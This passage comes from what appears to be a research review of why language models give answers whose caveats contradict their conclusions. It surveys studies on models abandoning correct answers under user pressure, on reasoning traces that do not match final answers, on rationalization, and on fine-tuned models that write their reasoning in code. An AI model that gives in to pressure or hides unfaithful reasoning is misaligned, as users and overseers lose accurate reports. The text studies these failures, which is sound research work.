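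In the probes, Qwen 3.5 named the fault from scratch in 77% of the records but chose correctly between two candidates in only 53%, although a model that can name the fault should be able to pick it out of a pair. With 43 records per figure, chance could explain part of that difference. The limit of 1,024 tokens per reply also left the models little room to work through 22 experiments on an unknown network. Reasoning models with more tokens might derive the predictions better.

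Predicting a reading from the hidden gene network is also much harder than judging the baker's grant. The model would have to work out for itself how the genes interact, but it needs only the ordinary meaning of "closed" to see that nobody can apply to a closed scheme. The probes offer a good explanation for caveats whose consequences are hard to derive, such as a note about an obscure tax rule, but they don't explain why a model would miss an obvious consequence.

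### When the inference is easy

Some failures do involve short inferences. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about the simulated organisms, describes a simple test for one kind of fault. A signal stuck on can look the same as a gene stuck high, but switching on the suspected signal tells them apart, because a signal that is already on should produce no further effect. A stuck signal was the true cause in 56 sessions, and agents ran this test before their diagnosis in 36 of them. Only one of the 56 diagnoses earned any credit, and it named the right signal but the wrong type of fault. The researchers have since fixed software problems that affect some of the paper's results, so the counts may change.

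*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model recommends walking or driving to a car wash 100 metres away. The decisive fact is that the car has to be there. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered under one long production prompt, seven of its 20 answers stated this fact, but five of those seven did not recommend driving. Four other answers recommended driving without stating the fact.

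Those five answers are close to a headline–caveat conflict, though the scoring relied on matching phrases, and some of them may have made no clear recommendation. In a further run with a short prompt that asked only for structured reasoning, all 100 answers stated the fact and recommended driving. The model could clearly make the inference, and whether it did depended on the surrounding text.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) suggests that surrounding text can interfere with a model's use of facts it has stated correctly. In its generated decision problems, set in a household and in customer service, a few facts together determine the correct action. Vega-27B, a model built for fast decisions, reported those facts correctly 99.9% of the time but chose the right action only 69.1% of the time when given the full trace. Its accuracy was 91.8% when it received only those facts and 52.0% when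 irrelevant facts followed them. In 216 of its 371 errors, it acted on a true fact that had no role in the procedure.

In these problems, the wrong decision comes from relying on a true statement other than the one that should have settled the matter, not from ignorance or misreading. A long answer with many notes could create the same difficulty.

Sometimes a model may even do part of the inference internally without the result reaching its answer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) describes models that read individual facts from images accurately but then make choices that conflict with those facts taken together, for example when finding a path. Probes of the models' internal states could still identify which items belonged to the correct solution. Passing the extracted facts to an ordinary computer program also recovered difficult decisions, much as supplying the predictions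 helped in the gene networks.

A model can also fail to apply a rule it has just repeated. Some models, for example, define a rhyme scheme correctly and then break it. The prompt in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) explained that a field marked "NOT_SUPPLIED" was unknown, not false, and allowed the model to look up the missing value. In one case, the model acknowledged this rule in its trace, didn't look up the value, and contradicted the rule in its final answer.

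### Errors about facts the model knows

A model can also get a fact wrong within a long argument that it would get right if asked about it separately. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen3 models solve 2,500 problems, mostly mathematical. For each wrong answer, a larger model found the first sentence where the solution went wrong. If that sentence contained a factual error, the larger model wrote a separate question about the fact and put it to the small model.

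Qwen3-4B-Instruct got about a third of the problems wrong. In 68% of those cases, it made a factual error in its solution but answered the separate question correctly. With a different large model as the judge, the share was 59%. A related model, asked to add up the proper divisors of 220, listed all 11 correctly but gave their sum as 304 instead of 284.

Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to interference from the surrounding reasoning. Asking the question separately isn't enough to establish this, because a model that occasionally slips in addition will usually get the same sum right on a second attempt. Their other experiment is better evidence, because adding irrelevant conditions to a set of school mathematics problems lowered the same model's accuracy from 89.7% to 75.1%.

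In these errors the model misstates a fact it knows, whereas in a headline–caveat conflict it states the fact correctly but doesn't use it. A baker's adviser making this kind of error would write that the scheme is open. A smaller category in the study is more relevant. It covers solutions in which a sentence contradicts the conditions of the problem or something the solution has already established. One judge placed 21% of the wrong answers in this category, and the other placed 29%.

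### New evidence beside an old answer

A model may fail to use a decisive fact because its own earlier answer is already in the conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that four open-weight models gave without sources. They then asked each question again with passages that contained the correct answer. In some runs, they also inserted the model's own wrong answer as an earlier turn.

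Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, answered 73.2% of the questions correctly when given only the passages. After a confident statement of its earlier wrong answer, accuracy fell to 57.2%, and the model repeated that answer in 27.5% of responses. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell to 40.3%, and the model gave that answer in 49.1% of responses.

The other three models repeated a confident wrong answer in only 0.6% to 3.0% of responses, and their accuracy stayed within about two points of its usual level. Insistence reduced accuracy for one of them, gpt-oss, by 12.6 points, but that model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

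Nemotron's errors fit early commitment better than a missing inference. When no earlier answer was present, it answered 383 questions correctly, so it could evidently infer those answers from the passages. With the same passages, the confident statement led it to repeat the wrong answer on 82 of those questions. The study doesn't report whether those 82 responses also mentioned the evidence, so it is unclear how many contradicted themselves.

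Agents that search for their own sources can fail at other points. Even when the researchers put the right page at the top of the first search results, agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the episodes. When Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start, it used up all its search rounds and gave no answer in 19 of 51 episodes. An agent's wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that it failed to use a fact, unless the record shows that it read that fact.

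Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found models that reported the decisive fact but did not act on it. They deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset and asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. One agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In 35% of runs across three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, agents stated that such altered data could not settle the question. In 84% of those runs, they still gave the benchmark's original answer.

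The note about PECAM1 undercuts the answer without refuting it. Reversing the evidence is a harder test, since the data then favour a different answer. The Claude agents followed the reversed data in 58% of runs on ten gene questions, and in 93% after the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The agents could analyse the data, but what they already knew about the genes probably competed with it. This fits the two-source hypothesis better than a missing inference.

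A model may also act on a decisive fact without saying so. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models sometimes notice that a problem has no consistent solution and still present it as solved. In several cases involving Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, the answers were correct for the stated mechanics if one conflicting gauge value was ignored, so the models had in effect removed the contradiction and solved the problem that remained.

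### Conclusions that do not carry forward

*Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation*, a 2026 forum post by Hoffman, gives a more ambitious account based on a handful of conversations with chatbots. In one, ChatGPT worked through official data on how long poultry must stay at a given temperature to be safe. It agreed that 145°F was safe if held for long enough, but in later replies it kept drifting back towards the standard 165°F. In another, Grok both affirmed and denied in the same reply that the targets of Iranian missile strikes were exclusively military.

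Hoffman proposes that a model can derive such a conclusion but cannot keep it as a premise for later reasoning. The post, which includes a summary written by Claude, links this to ideology. According to the post, training text presents some policy choices as plain facts and one party as the rule-breaker, and models falter when their own analysis would show that every party was making choices.

One commenter argued that developers probably train models to hedge about military conflicts and food safety, which would explain the behaviour without any ideology. Hoffman replied that such training should produce more open hedging, but the models had contradicted themselves and dropped conclusions they had just reached. Another commenter read the linked Claude conversation and found the disputed passage muddled, with no clear sign of a taboo. A third objected to using Claude to analyse its own output.

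The idea that a model can reach a conclusion and fail to use it doesn't depend on the post's claim about ideology. It also fits the car-wash answers, where no party's blame is at stake. But a few conversations steered by one person, with no neutral questions for comparison, can't show that politically or morally loaded conclusions are especially likely to go unused, so the post is best read as a hypothesis to test.

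### A model that combines conflicting evidence well

There is also evidence that some recent models take a refuting fact into account quite consistently. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene, along with results from related experiments. They then asked the models for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

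To test how models combine conflicting results, the researchers took one supporting result and made an opposite version of equal size. They measured how far each result shifted the model's odds when it appeared alone, then how far the pair shifted them together. They expressed each shift as a weight of evidence w, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change:

inconsistency = |w(both) − w(supporting) − w(refuting)|

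A score of zero means the effect of the pair equals the sum of the separate effects. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.26 (a discrepancy of about 6% in the odds), the best of any model tested. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.55 (about 43%). Qwen3, a much smaller model, scored 7.54 (nearly sixfold) when it answered immediately, but 2.87 when it reasoned first.

A model that ignored all evidence would also score zero, so the measure means little by itself. The models here do seem to have used the evidence, because supporting results raised every model's estimates on average and refuting results lowered them. Although the models updated consistently, neither GPT-5.6-Sol nor Claude Opus 5 forecast significantly better than someone who always said 50%, and both changed their estimates by more than the outcomes justified.

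These results are evidence against the claim that language models in general cannot use a refuting fact when judging a conclusion. But the task makes this unusually easy, because the evidence appears next to a single hypothesis and the model must give one number that reflects both. A user who wants help with a grant doesn't ask the model to reconsider its advice to apply after it notes the closing date.

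## Can training, answer format or user pressure cause the conflict?

A headline and a caveat can also conflict because something affects only one of them. Training may teach a model to add caveats out of habit, or may reward only the headline. A required format may allow only one choice, and an insistent user may get the model to change its recommendation but not the facts around it. Any of these could happen alongside early commitment, recall or a missing inference.

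### Do hedges carry information?

If a model adds qualifications by habit, some will clash with the conclusion by accident. Researchers can look for this habit by comparing hedge phrases such as "I think" and "probably" with how sure the model seems to be.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, made that comparison for 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence s in an answer, they had the model answer the same question K more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

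confidence(s) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict s) ÷ K

They then averaged this over all the sentences that contained a given phrase to find what the phrase means in that model's usage. The test is lenient because a model could use "perhaps" for things it is nearly sure of and still pass, as long as it did so consistently.

The models still did poorly. Within a dataset, average confidence varied little from phrase to phrase, with a standard deviation of 8% to 29% of the mean, although confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. The averages also shifted between datasets. Using a phrase's average to predict confidence in new sentences gave a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

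The ranking of phrases looked more stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between datasets for Qwen3-32B, but this fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. So for that model, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar drop, though the small Qwen3-1.7B did not. The prompt asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence, so the results may differ for long answers with unprompted hedges.

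A model might hedge badly because it can't tell how uncertain it is, or because it can't put a known uncertainty into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested only the second problem. They gave 100 samples from a known probability distribution to nine models, including GPT-5.4. The models chose from seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and from a similar list describing how uncertain the estimate was. They usually chose the same phrase when asked again, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the exact summary figures didn't fix this.

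The uncertainty result is less damning than it sounds. All the distributions were narrow, with a standard deviation of at most about seven percentage points. A model could reasonably call every one of them fairly certain, but the scoring penalised models that used few of the phrases.

Hedges can be informative when their information comes from another source. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) built a system for questions where the supplied context and the model's own knowledge may disagree. Its answers have the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." The table shows how often the second claim was right for each wording.

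| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or similar | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or similar | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or similar | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the wording becomes less confident. However, a separate small network had rated each fact the model recalled, and the prompt told the model to match its wording to those ratings. The table therefore shows that a model can pass on good ratings, but not that it hedges this accurately on its own. Even with the ratings, Qwen wrote no hedge in 67% of its answers, and about 41% of those answers were wrong.

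None of these studies measures caveats that can refute a model's conclusion, such as "The scheme closed last month", which states a fact that a reader can check. A hedge describes the model's confidence, so a badly calibrated one can mislead a reader about how much to trust an answer without contradicting it.

Boilerplate caveats also rarely contradict the headline. Advice to consult a professional, for example, is compatible with almost any headline. A stock caveat causes a conflict only when it contains a definite rule that the headline breaks, such as leaving 24 hours between coats of paint. Habit could well produce that kind of conflict, but it could not produce the note that a particular user's smoke alarm is a sealed unit, because that note depends on the product code the user gave.

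### Rewards for the final answer alone

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program checks only the final answer, so a response with the right answer gets the full reward even if its reasoning contradicts that answer. If the right answer is 12, a response that reasons its way to 15 but answers 12 gets the same reward as one that reasons its way to 12 and answers 12. GRPO, a common training method, then gives every token in a response the same credit, so training makes the faulty reasoning more likely along with the right answer.

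Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, measured what this does to a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on five benchmarks from 49.0% to 53.6%. But the share of answers that were both right and consistent with their reasoning, according to a judge model, hardly changed, going from 47.3% to 47.4%. Right answers that did not match their reasoning therefore rose from 1.7% to 6.2% of all responses.

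The researchers then had a model rank the right answers to each question by the quality of their reasoning and added a reward based on the ranking. Accuracy reached 55.9%, and only 1.2% of responses were right but inconsistent.

An earlier method, from Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, rewards consistency more directly. Their model watched videos of everyday activities and chose the next action. After ordinary training, it suggested in one response that the person should move a ball to the golf tee, then answered "hit ball with club". Their reward for a response is

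reward = accuracy + format + λ × accuracy × 1[the reasoning supports the answer]

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. To check the condition, a slowly updated copy of the model reads the question and the reasoning, and computes how likely the answer is. The condition holds if this likelihood is roughly average or better among the right answers to the same question.

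The share of responses whose reasoning supported the answer rose from 57.9% with ordinary training to 82.4%. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 57.0% on questions like those in training, from 53.2% to 57.0% in unfamiliar kitchens, and from 46.7% to 53.4% on unfamiliar tasks.

The bonus accounts for only part of the improvement, because Chen and colleagues also removed a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Removing the penalty alone raised consistency to 70.0%, about half of the total gain, and accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to 51.3%, about two-thirds of the total gain in accuracy. Another version of the reward achieved the highest consistency, 86.4%, but only 49.4% accuracy on those tasks, so more consistent reasoning doesn't always come with better answers.

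In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found mixed results for small models. They trained four on image questions, and mismatches between reasoning and answers persisted throughout ordinary training and often became more common. They then trained a small classifier to recognise mismatches and used its score as an extra reward. The table shows some of their best and worst results.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, consistency reward | Mismatches, ordinary training | Mismatches, consistency reward |
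|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 76.1% | 76.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | 13.0% | 17.0% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | 59.4% | 61.3% | 10.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MathVision | 15.4% | 11.7% | 47.0% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | PuzzleVQA | 51.1% | 63.4% | 100% | 99.9% |

Cao and colleagues count reasoning that never reaches a conclusion as a mismatch, and suggest that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning. This probably explains why the smallest model's mismatch rate was close to 100%, since it is very unlikely to have contradicted itself in almost every response.

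Ordinary rewards can also leave a text-only model's reasoning without much purpose. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, one at a time. To measure how much its answers depended on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after each token:

importance = (1/T) ∑ₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

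Here pₖ is the probability of the final answer after k of the T reasoning tokens, and JS measures the difference between two probabilities and is 0 when they are equal. Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1, meaning the answer was more or less settled before the reasoning began. A separate measure of whether another model could work from the reasoning without seeing the question fell on 17 tasks.

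On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one that reasoned first, so the reasoning contributed little to the answers. Adding a reward for either measure generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Small gaps between rewards, such as the half-percentage-point difference in accuracy in the first row of the table, could easily be noise. *Why2Speak* (2026), which also tested a reward for depending on one's own reasoning, warns that comparisons based on single training runs can mislead because reinforcement learning involves chance.

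All of these experiments compare reasoning with an answer. The same mechanism could affect a visible response if the reward depended on the headline and not on the notes below it. But it would usually leave a false remark next to a true headline, the opposite of the baker's problem, because a reward for right answers should make false headlines rarer. When reasoning and answer disagreed in the models that Cao and colleagues trained, the answer was right more often than the reasoning.

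It also applies poorly to advice, since no program can check whether a baker should apply for a grant. Developers can train on ratings of whole responses instead. A rater who likes clear recommendations and lists of risks might reward an answer for having both, without checking that they agree. That would be a more direct cause of headline–caveat conflicts, but the experiments above do not test it.

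### Formats with no room for conditions

Suppose a user asks whether they can claim a tax deduction for a home office, and the model must fill in a form with "yes" or "no" and then notes. In free text, the model might write "Yes if you are self-employed, but not if you are an employee." The form turns this into "Yes", with a note that employees cannot claim. If the user never mentioned their job, the note only limits the scope of the answer, but if they said they are an employee, the answer contradicts itself. The model made the mistake, but the form made it easier by moving the condition into the notes. If the condition had stayed in the main answer, the model would have had to decide which half applied.

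When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the ChatGPT Health vignettes, many free-text replies included conditions of this kind, which a forced choice would have hidden.

Some formats don't allow the right kind of answer. Pham Van and Tran's prompts asked for the name of an entity, so models answered the yes-or-no question "Does absinthe come from Switzerland?" with "Switzerland".

The number of possible answers also affects how often a model's reasoning conflicts with its conclusion. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on a set of mathematics problems, models very rarely combined a right answer with invalid reasoning, or the reverse. It attributes this to the large number of possible solutions, which makes it hard to be right by accident. Mismatches were more common when models had to pick the better of two responses, where a model that reasons badly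 can still be right half the time by chance.

A short answer can also omit a fact that the model could have stated. Pham Van and Tran replaced the correct fact in the supplied context with a wrong one. The correct name appeared in 3.4% of outputs when Qwen gave only a short answer, compared with 63.6% in the system that reports the context and the model's knowledge separately.

This comparison changes more than the format, because the system also has the model list what it knows before answering. Without that list, the system's overall score was about the same as that of the short answers (23.6 against 22.6, counting percent correct minus percent wrong), so the longer format helped mainly because the model could draw on the list.

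The system still chose a wrong final answer in some of these cases, and in about half of them it labelled the two sources as conflicting. A response that included both claims without such a label would leave the reader with an unexplained contradiction. Formats with separate fields for a recommendation and risks could produce many conflicts this way if nothing requires the model to compare the fields.

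Answer format is a good explanation for the conflict when the caveat contains a condition that belonged in the conclusion. It explains much less in free conversation, where the baker's adviser, for example, could have written "apply if the scheme reopens".

### When the user pushes back

A user who objects to an answer usually objects to its conclusion, so a model that gives in may change its conclusion but not its reasons. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* with three sets of 700 questions, covering general knowledge, academic subjects and school mathematics. After the model's first answer, they challenged the model eight times without new evidence. The challenges included "Are you sure?", appeals to experts or majority opinion, and suggestions of a particular wrong answer.

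After each round, one model read the reasoning trace and extracted its conclusion without seeing the question or the right answer. Comparing this with the answer the user would see gives four possible outcomes:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace right** | The model holds its position | The answer gives way but the trace does not |
| **Trace wrong** | The answer is right despite the trace | The trace and the answer both fail |

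They call the top-right outcome "unfaithful capitulation". In one example, the question was where in the throat tonsil tissue is found. When asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the options again and concluded C was correct, but then told the user the answer was D.

The main measure is how often the trace was still right in the first round where a right answer turned wrong. Qwen3-32B can run with or without a separate reasoning trace, so the two modes can be compared on the same questions. The counts in the last column were calculated from the published percentages.

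| Questions | Separate trace | First flips | Reasoning still right | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Yes | 67 | 50.7% | 34 |
| General knowledge | No | 179 | 12.8% | 23 |
| Academic subjects | Yes | 40 | 50.0% | 20 |
| Academic subjects | No | 82 | 14.6% | 12 |
| School mathematics | Yes | 25 | 32.0% | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that separate reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers, but the counts suggest a more modest effect. Turning the trace off more than doubled the number of flips, and in most of them the reasoning changed along with the answer. The number of split responses, in which the reasoning and answer disagree, changed much less, falling from 34 to 23 and from 20 to 12. So a separate trace made the model considerably less likely to give in to pressure and somewhat more likely to contradict itself.

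When the researchers removed the answer options from the general-knowledge questions, the share of answers that flipped rose from 12.0% to 25.4%. The trace was still right in 55.1% of those flips, close to the 50.7% with options. So multiple choice doesn't seem to cause the split, though it may help a model resist pressure.

The labels seem fairly reliable. In a check of 100 of the split traces, GPT-4o extracted the same conclusion as the label from 86, a different conclusion from one, and no clear conclusion from 13. Some of these traces are evidently less decisive than the tonsil example.

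The source of the wrong answer is less clear. In 84% of split responses, the model gave the right letter the highest probability just before writing its answer. The researchers infer that something overrides the right letter afterwards. Chance could explain some of these cases, because a model that samples its words will sometimes write an unlikely letter, and the researchers selected responses with wrong answers. But chance would not explain why the failures were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong letter.

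Whenever the trace and the answer disagreed, the researchers had the model write a new answer to match the trace's conclusion, but this made things worse. On the general-knowledge questions, it turned a right answer wrong in 56% of attempts and corrected a wrong one in only 13%. They attribute this to the pressured traces, which contain both the user's suggestion and the right option.

Most of these splits would not look like headline–caveat conflicts to a user, because the correct reasoning is in a trace that products often hide. The closest match is Gemma 4, which the researchers ran without a separate trace and asked to reason in its visible answer. Its reasoning was right in four of its 21 flips on general knowledge and two of its nine on academic subjects. Six responses are too few for a useful rate, but they show that a model can reason correctly in its visible answer and still give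 in.

Pressure is most plausible as a cause when the headline has moved towards something the user said. It can't explain a conflict in a first reply to a neutral question, such as a request for help paying for an oven. But a first message can also apply pressure, as when a traveller writes that they have already decided on the 9.40 train. All eight challenges came after the model's first answer, so they don't show how often an opening message has the same effect.

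## How could one tell these explanations apart in a given answer?

Asking the model why it gave the advice would provide only weak evidence. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open-weight models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so a model could not have made different choices in different runs. Yet when asked later, the models named options spread across all ten. Once random sampling had put an option into the conversation, the models' explanations supported it, whichever it was.

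A more informative test is to change one thing about the prompt, run the model many times and see whether the conflict goes away. But the first step is to rerun the original prompt, because the headline may have been an unlucky random draw. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, models answered yes-or-no questions about a log they had just read. Where the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one response in five was false, sometimes even though the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability. A conflict that appears in two of 100 fresh runs may be due to chance alone, but one that appears in 60 needs another explanation.

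### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts for seven tests. The row for two sources assumes that the model recalled the headline and worked out the caveat.

| Explanation | Evidence first, conclusion last | Caveat's fact in the prompt | Fact asked alone | Inference supplied | Opposite headline forced | Format or pressure changed | Probe before any text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
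| Early commitment | Headline stays, evidence favours it | Headline stays, with an excuse | Right | Headline stays, with an excuse | Caveats switch sides | Little change | Headline readable |
| Two sources | Conflict rarer | Conflict rarer | Right | Conflict rarer | Same caveats | Little change | Headline readable |
| Unused fact | Conflict rarer or unchanged | Little change | Right | Conflict rarer | Same caveats | Little change | No clear prediction |
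| Training, format or pressure | Little change | Little change | Right, or wrong if the caveat is a habit | Little change | Same caveats | Conflict rarer | Reading shifts with format or pressure |

These predictions follow from the logic of the explanations. Nobody seems to have tested all of them on real answers whose caveats contradict their conclusions, and each test has weaknesses.

If the conflict disappears when the evidence comes first, writing the headline early contributed to it. That doesn't show that the model had settled on the headline internally. The new conclusion will probably also seem more confident than the old one, but this isn't evidence that it's better, since Siegel and colleagues found that models tend to be more confident in predictions they make after an explanation.

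One test is to state the caveat's fact in the prompt, so the model has it before it starts answering. If the advice then changes, the model can work out what the fact implies, so in the original answer the fact probably came too late to affect the advice or came from a separate source. But a user who mentions that a grant scheme has closed is also hinting that this matters, and the hint may be part of the reason the advice changes.

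Asking for the fact alone tests whether the model can state it correctly. A wrong answer suggests that the caveat was a stock phrase or a guess, but a right answer fits all four explanations. The question needs a fresh conversation because models tend to stick to their earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model was biased toward keeping an answer presented as its own, but this bias largely vanished when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

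Supplying the inference means adding a sentence such as "A closed scheme cannot accept applications." The models in Gogleva and colleagues' study judged evidence much better with this kind of help. But such a sentence almost gives the model the answer, so a change of advice alone is weak evidence that a missing inference was the cause. If the model still recommends applying, a missing inference is probably not the cause.

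To force the opposite headline, one starts the answer with "Do not apply" and lets the model continue. If the model fits its text to its headline, it should now choose different facts or use the same ones to support the opposite conclusion. However, the imposed headline may itself cause the behaviour that the test is meant to detect. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compared three ways of hinting at an answer. Models rationalized more when asked to explain an answer already placed in their own earlier turn than when an expert suggested the answer or it was hidden in a tag.

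The rest of the conversation also affects whether a model accepts a choice it didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose the better of two texts, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials. DeepSeek-R1 was one of them, but its rate rose to 51.7% when its first reply had given a choice without reasons. When a user openly pressed the models to change their choice, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. A forced headline therefore shouldn't look like a user's demand, but this is hard to ensure with closed models. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) found that these models often treated inserted reasoning as written by the user.

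A better version is to rerun the prompt until the model writes the opposite headline on its own. If the headline comes first and there is no hidden trace, which headline a run gets depends only on chance, so the comparison is fair. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer the model's own text. In simulated scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, inserting handwritten sentences into its reasoning had small and unstable effects on what it did, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had larger effects.

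A researcher might test the effect of format by allowing "yes, if" answers, and the effect of pressure by deleting the user's stated preference. A shorter format can remove the conflict by leaving no room for the caveat, so the researcher has to check whether the caveat or the conclusion changed. Siegel and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared groups of models, because apparent differences in faithfulness were often due to the length of the explanations. Changing the prompt can't isolate the effects of training, which would require comparing two versions of a model trained differently.

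If a probe can read the headline before the model writes any text, the model may have committed to it early or recalled it, or the question may just be easy. The model may also represent an answer that it doesn't use. In two of their three models, Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes were over 86% accurate at identifying, at the end of the reasoning, which option a hint had favoured. Accuracy was high even when the model had not followed the hint.

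### A worked diagnosis

In this invented case, a user wants an easy houseplant for a dim sitting room and mentions a cat that chews everything. An open-weight model replies:

> Get a peace lily. It copes with low light and the odd missed watering.
>
> Note: Peace lilies are toxic to cats.

Suppose a researcher runs the original prompt and each variation 100 times. All the results below are made up.

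| Test | Invented result | Explanations it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Conflict in 62 runs | All four |
| Evidence first, conclusion last | Conflict in 31 runs | Two sources or an unused fact |
| Prompt states that peace lilies are toxic to cats | Conflict in 9 runs | Two sources |
| "Are peace lilies safe for cats?" asked alone | "No" in 98 runs | All four |
| Prompt adds that a cat that chews plants should not live with a toxic one | Conflict in 4 runs | Two sources or an unused fact |
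| Answer forced to begin "Get a peace lily" or "Avoid peace lilies" | The same facts about light and cats follow in about 90 runs either way | All except early commitment |
| One paragraph, with no separate note | Conflict in 57 runs | All except format |
| Probe before any text | AUC of 0.93 for whether the model will recommend a peace lily | Early commitment or two sources |

The best explanation is that the model recalled a stock recommendation for dim rooms and produced the warning separately. The probe result doesn't distinguish this from an early commitment to the conclusion, because we would expect the same result in either case. The forced headlines do distinguish them, because a model that fitted its text to its conclusion should have said less about the plant's virtues after the headline "Avoid peace lilies".

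An unused fact is harder to rule out. The drop to four runs doesn't help, because both remaining explanations predict it. The drop to nine is better evidence, because a model that couldn't work out what toxicity meant for this user should have kept recommending the plant. But mentioning the toxicity may itself have prompted the inference. The researcher could put a neutral fact in the same place, such as the colour of the flowers, to check whether an extra sentence alone changes the advice, but this wouldn't rule out a prompted inference.

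With 100 runs on each side, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance, so the fall from 62 to 57 counts as no change.

### Models trained to rationalize

One way to validate such tests is to build a model with a known defect and see which tests detect it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) did this with the reasoning traces of OLMo-3-7B-Think in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They used three puzzle tasks that are hard to solve without written reasoning. A small Qwen model scored 15% to 18% on them without reasoning and 92.5% to 100% with it.

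Researchers fine-tuned copies of OLMo on 5,000 examples per task. One copy learned to rationalize, because its prompts gave the correct answer while its training examples still contained full reasoning. Another learned to write its reasoning in a code, and a third learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task before answering. They trained a control copy on ordinary reasoning.

To detect rationalization, the researchers measured how much the answer depended on having any reasoning at all:

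necessity = (log p − log p₀) ÷ −(log p + log p₀)

Here p is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and p₀ is the probability of the same answer when the prompt tells the model not to reason. A score near 1 means the answer depends on the reasoning, and a score near 0 means it doesn't. Two similar measures replaced the reasoning with a paraphrase or with irrelevant reasoning of the same length.

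As training went on, necessity fell in the rationalizing copy relative to the control on all three tasks. The paraphrasing test detected the coded reasoning, though the signal sometimes weakened later in training, and the irrelevant-reasoning test detected the copy that wrote about another task. Different defects therefore produced different patterns of results, which a diagnostic table depends on.

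The result for rationalization is weaker than it looks, however, because the test prompt for that copy contained the correct answer even when it told the model not to reason. Almost any model could repeat that answer and get a low necessity score. The experiment shows that the measure detects unneeded reasoning, but not that it can detect an answer the model has formed by itself.

The formula also exaggerates small differences when the model is nearly certain. A fall in probability from 90% to 10% gives a score of 0.91, but a fall from 99% to 90% still gives 0.83, even though the model would nearly always have given the same answer without reasoning.

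### Fixing the answer and disturbing the question

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, used a method they call answer-conditioned probing, which doesn't require a specially trained model. The model states its answer first and then explains it. The researchers look for small changes to the question that spoil the explanation but leave the answer intact. They inserted random tokens amounting to a fifth of the question's length, then replaced the most influential ones to maximise

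change in explanation − λ × change in answer

where λ adjusts for the different lengths of the two parts.

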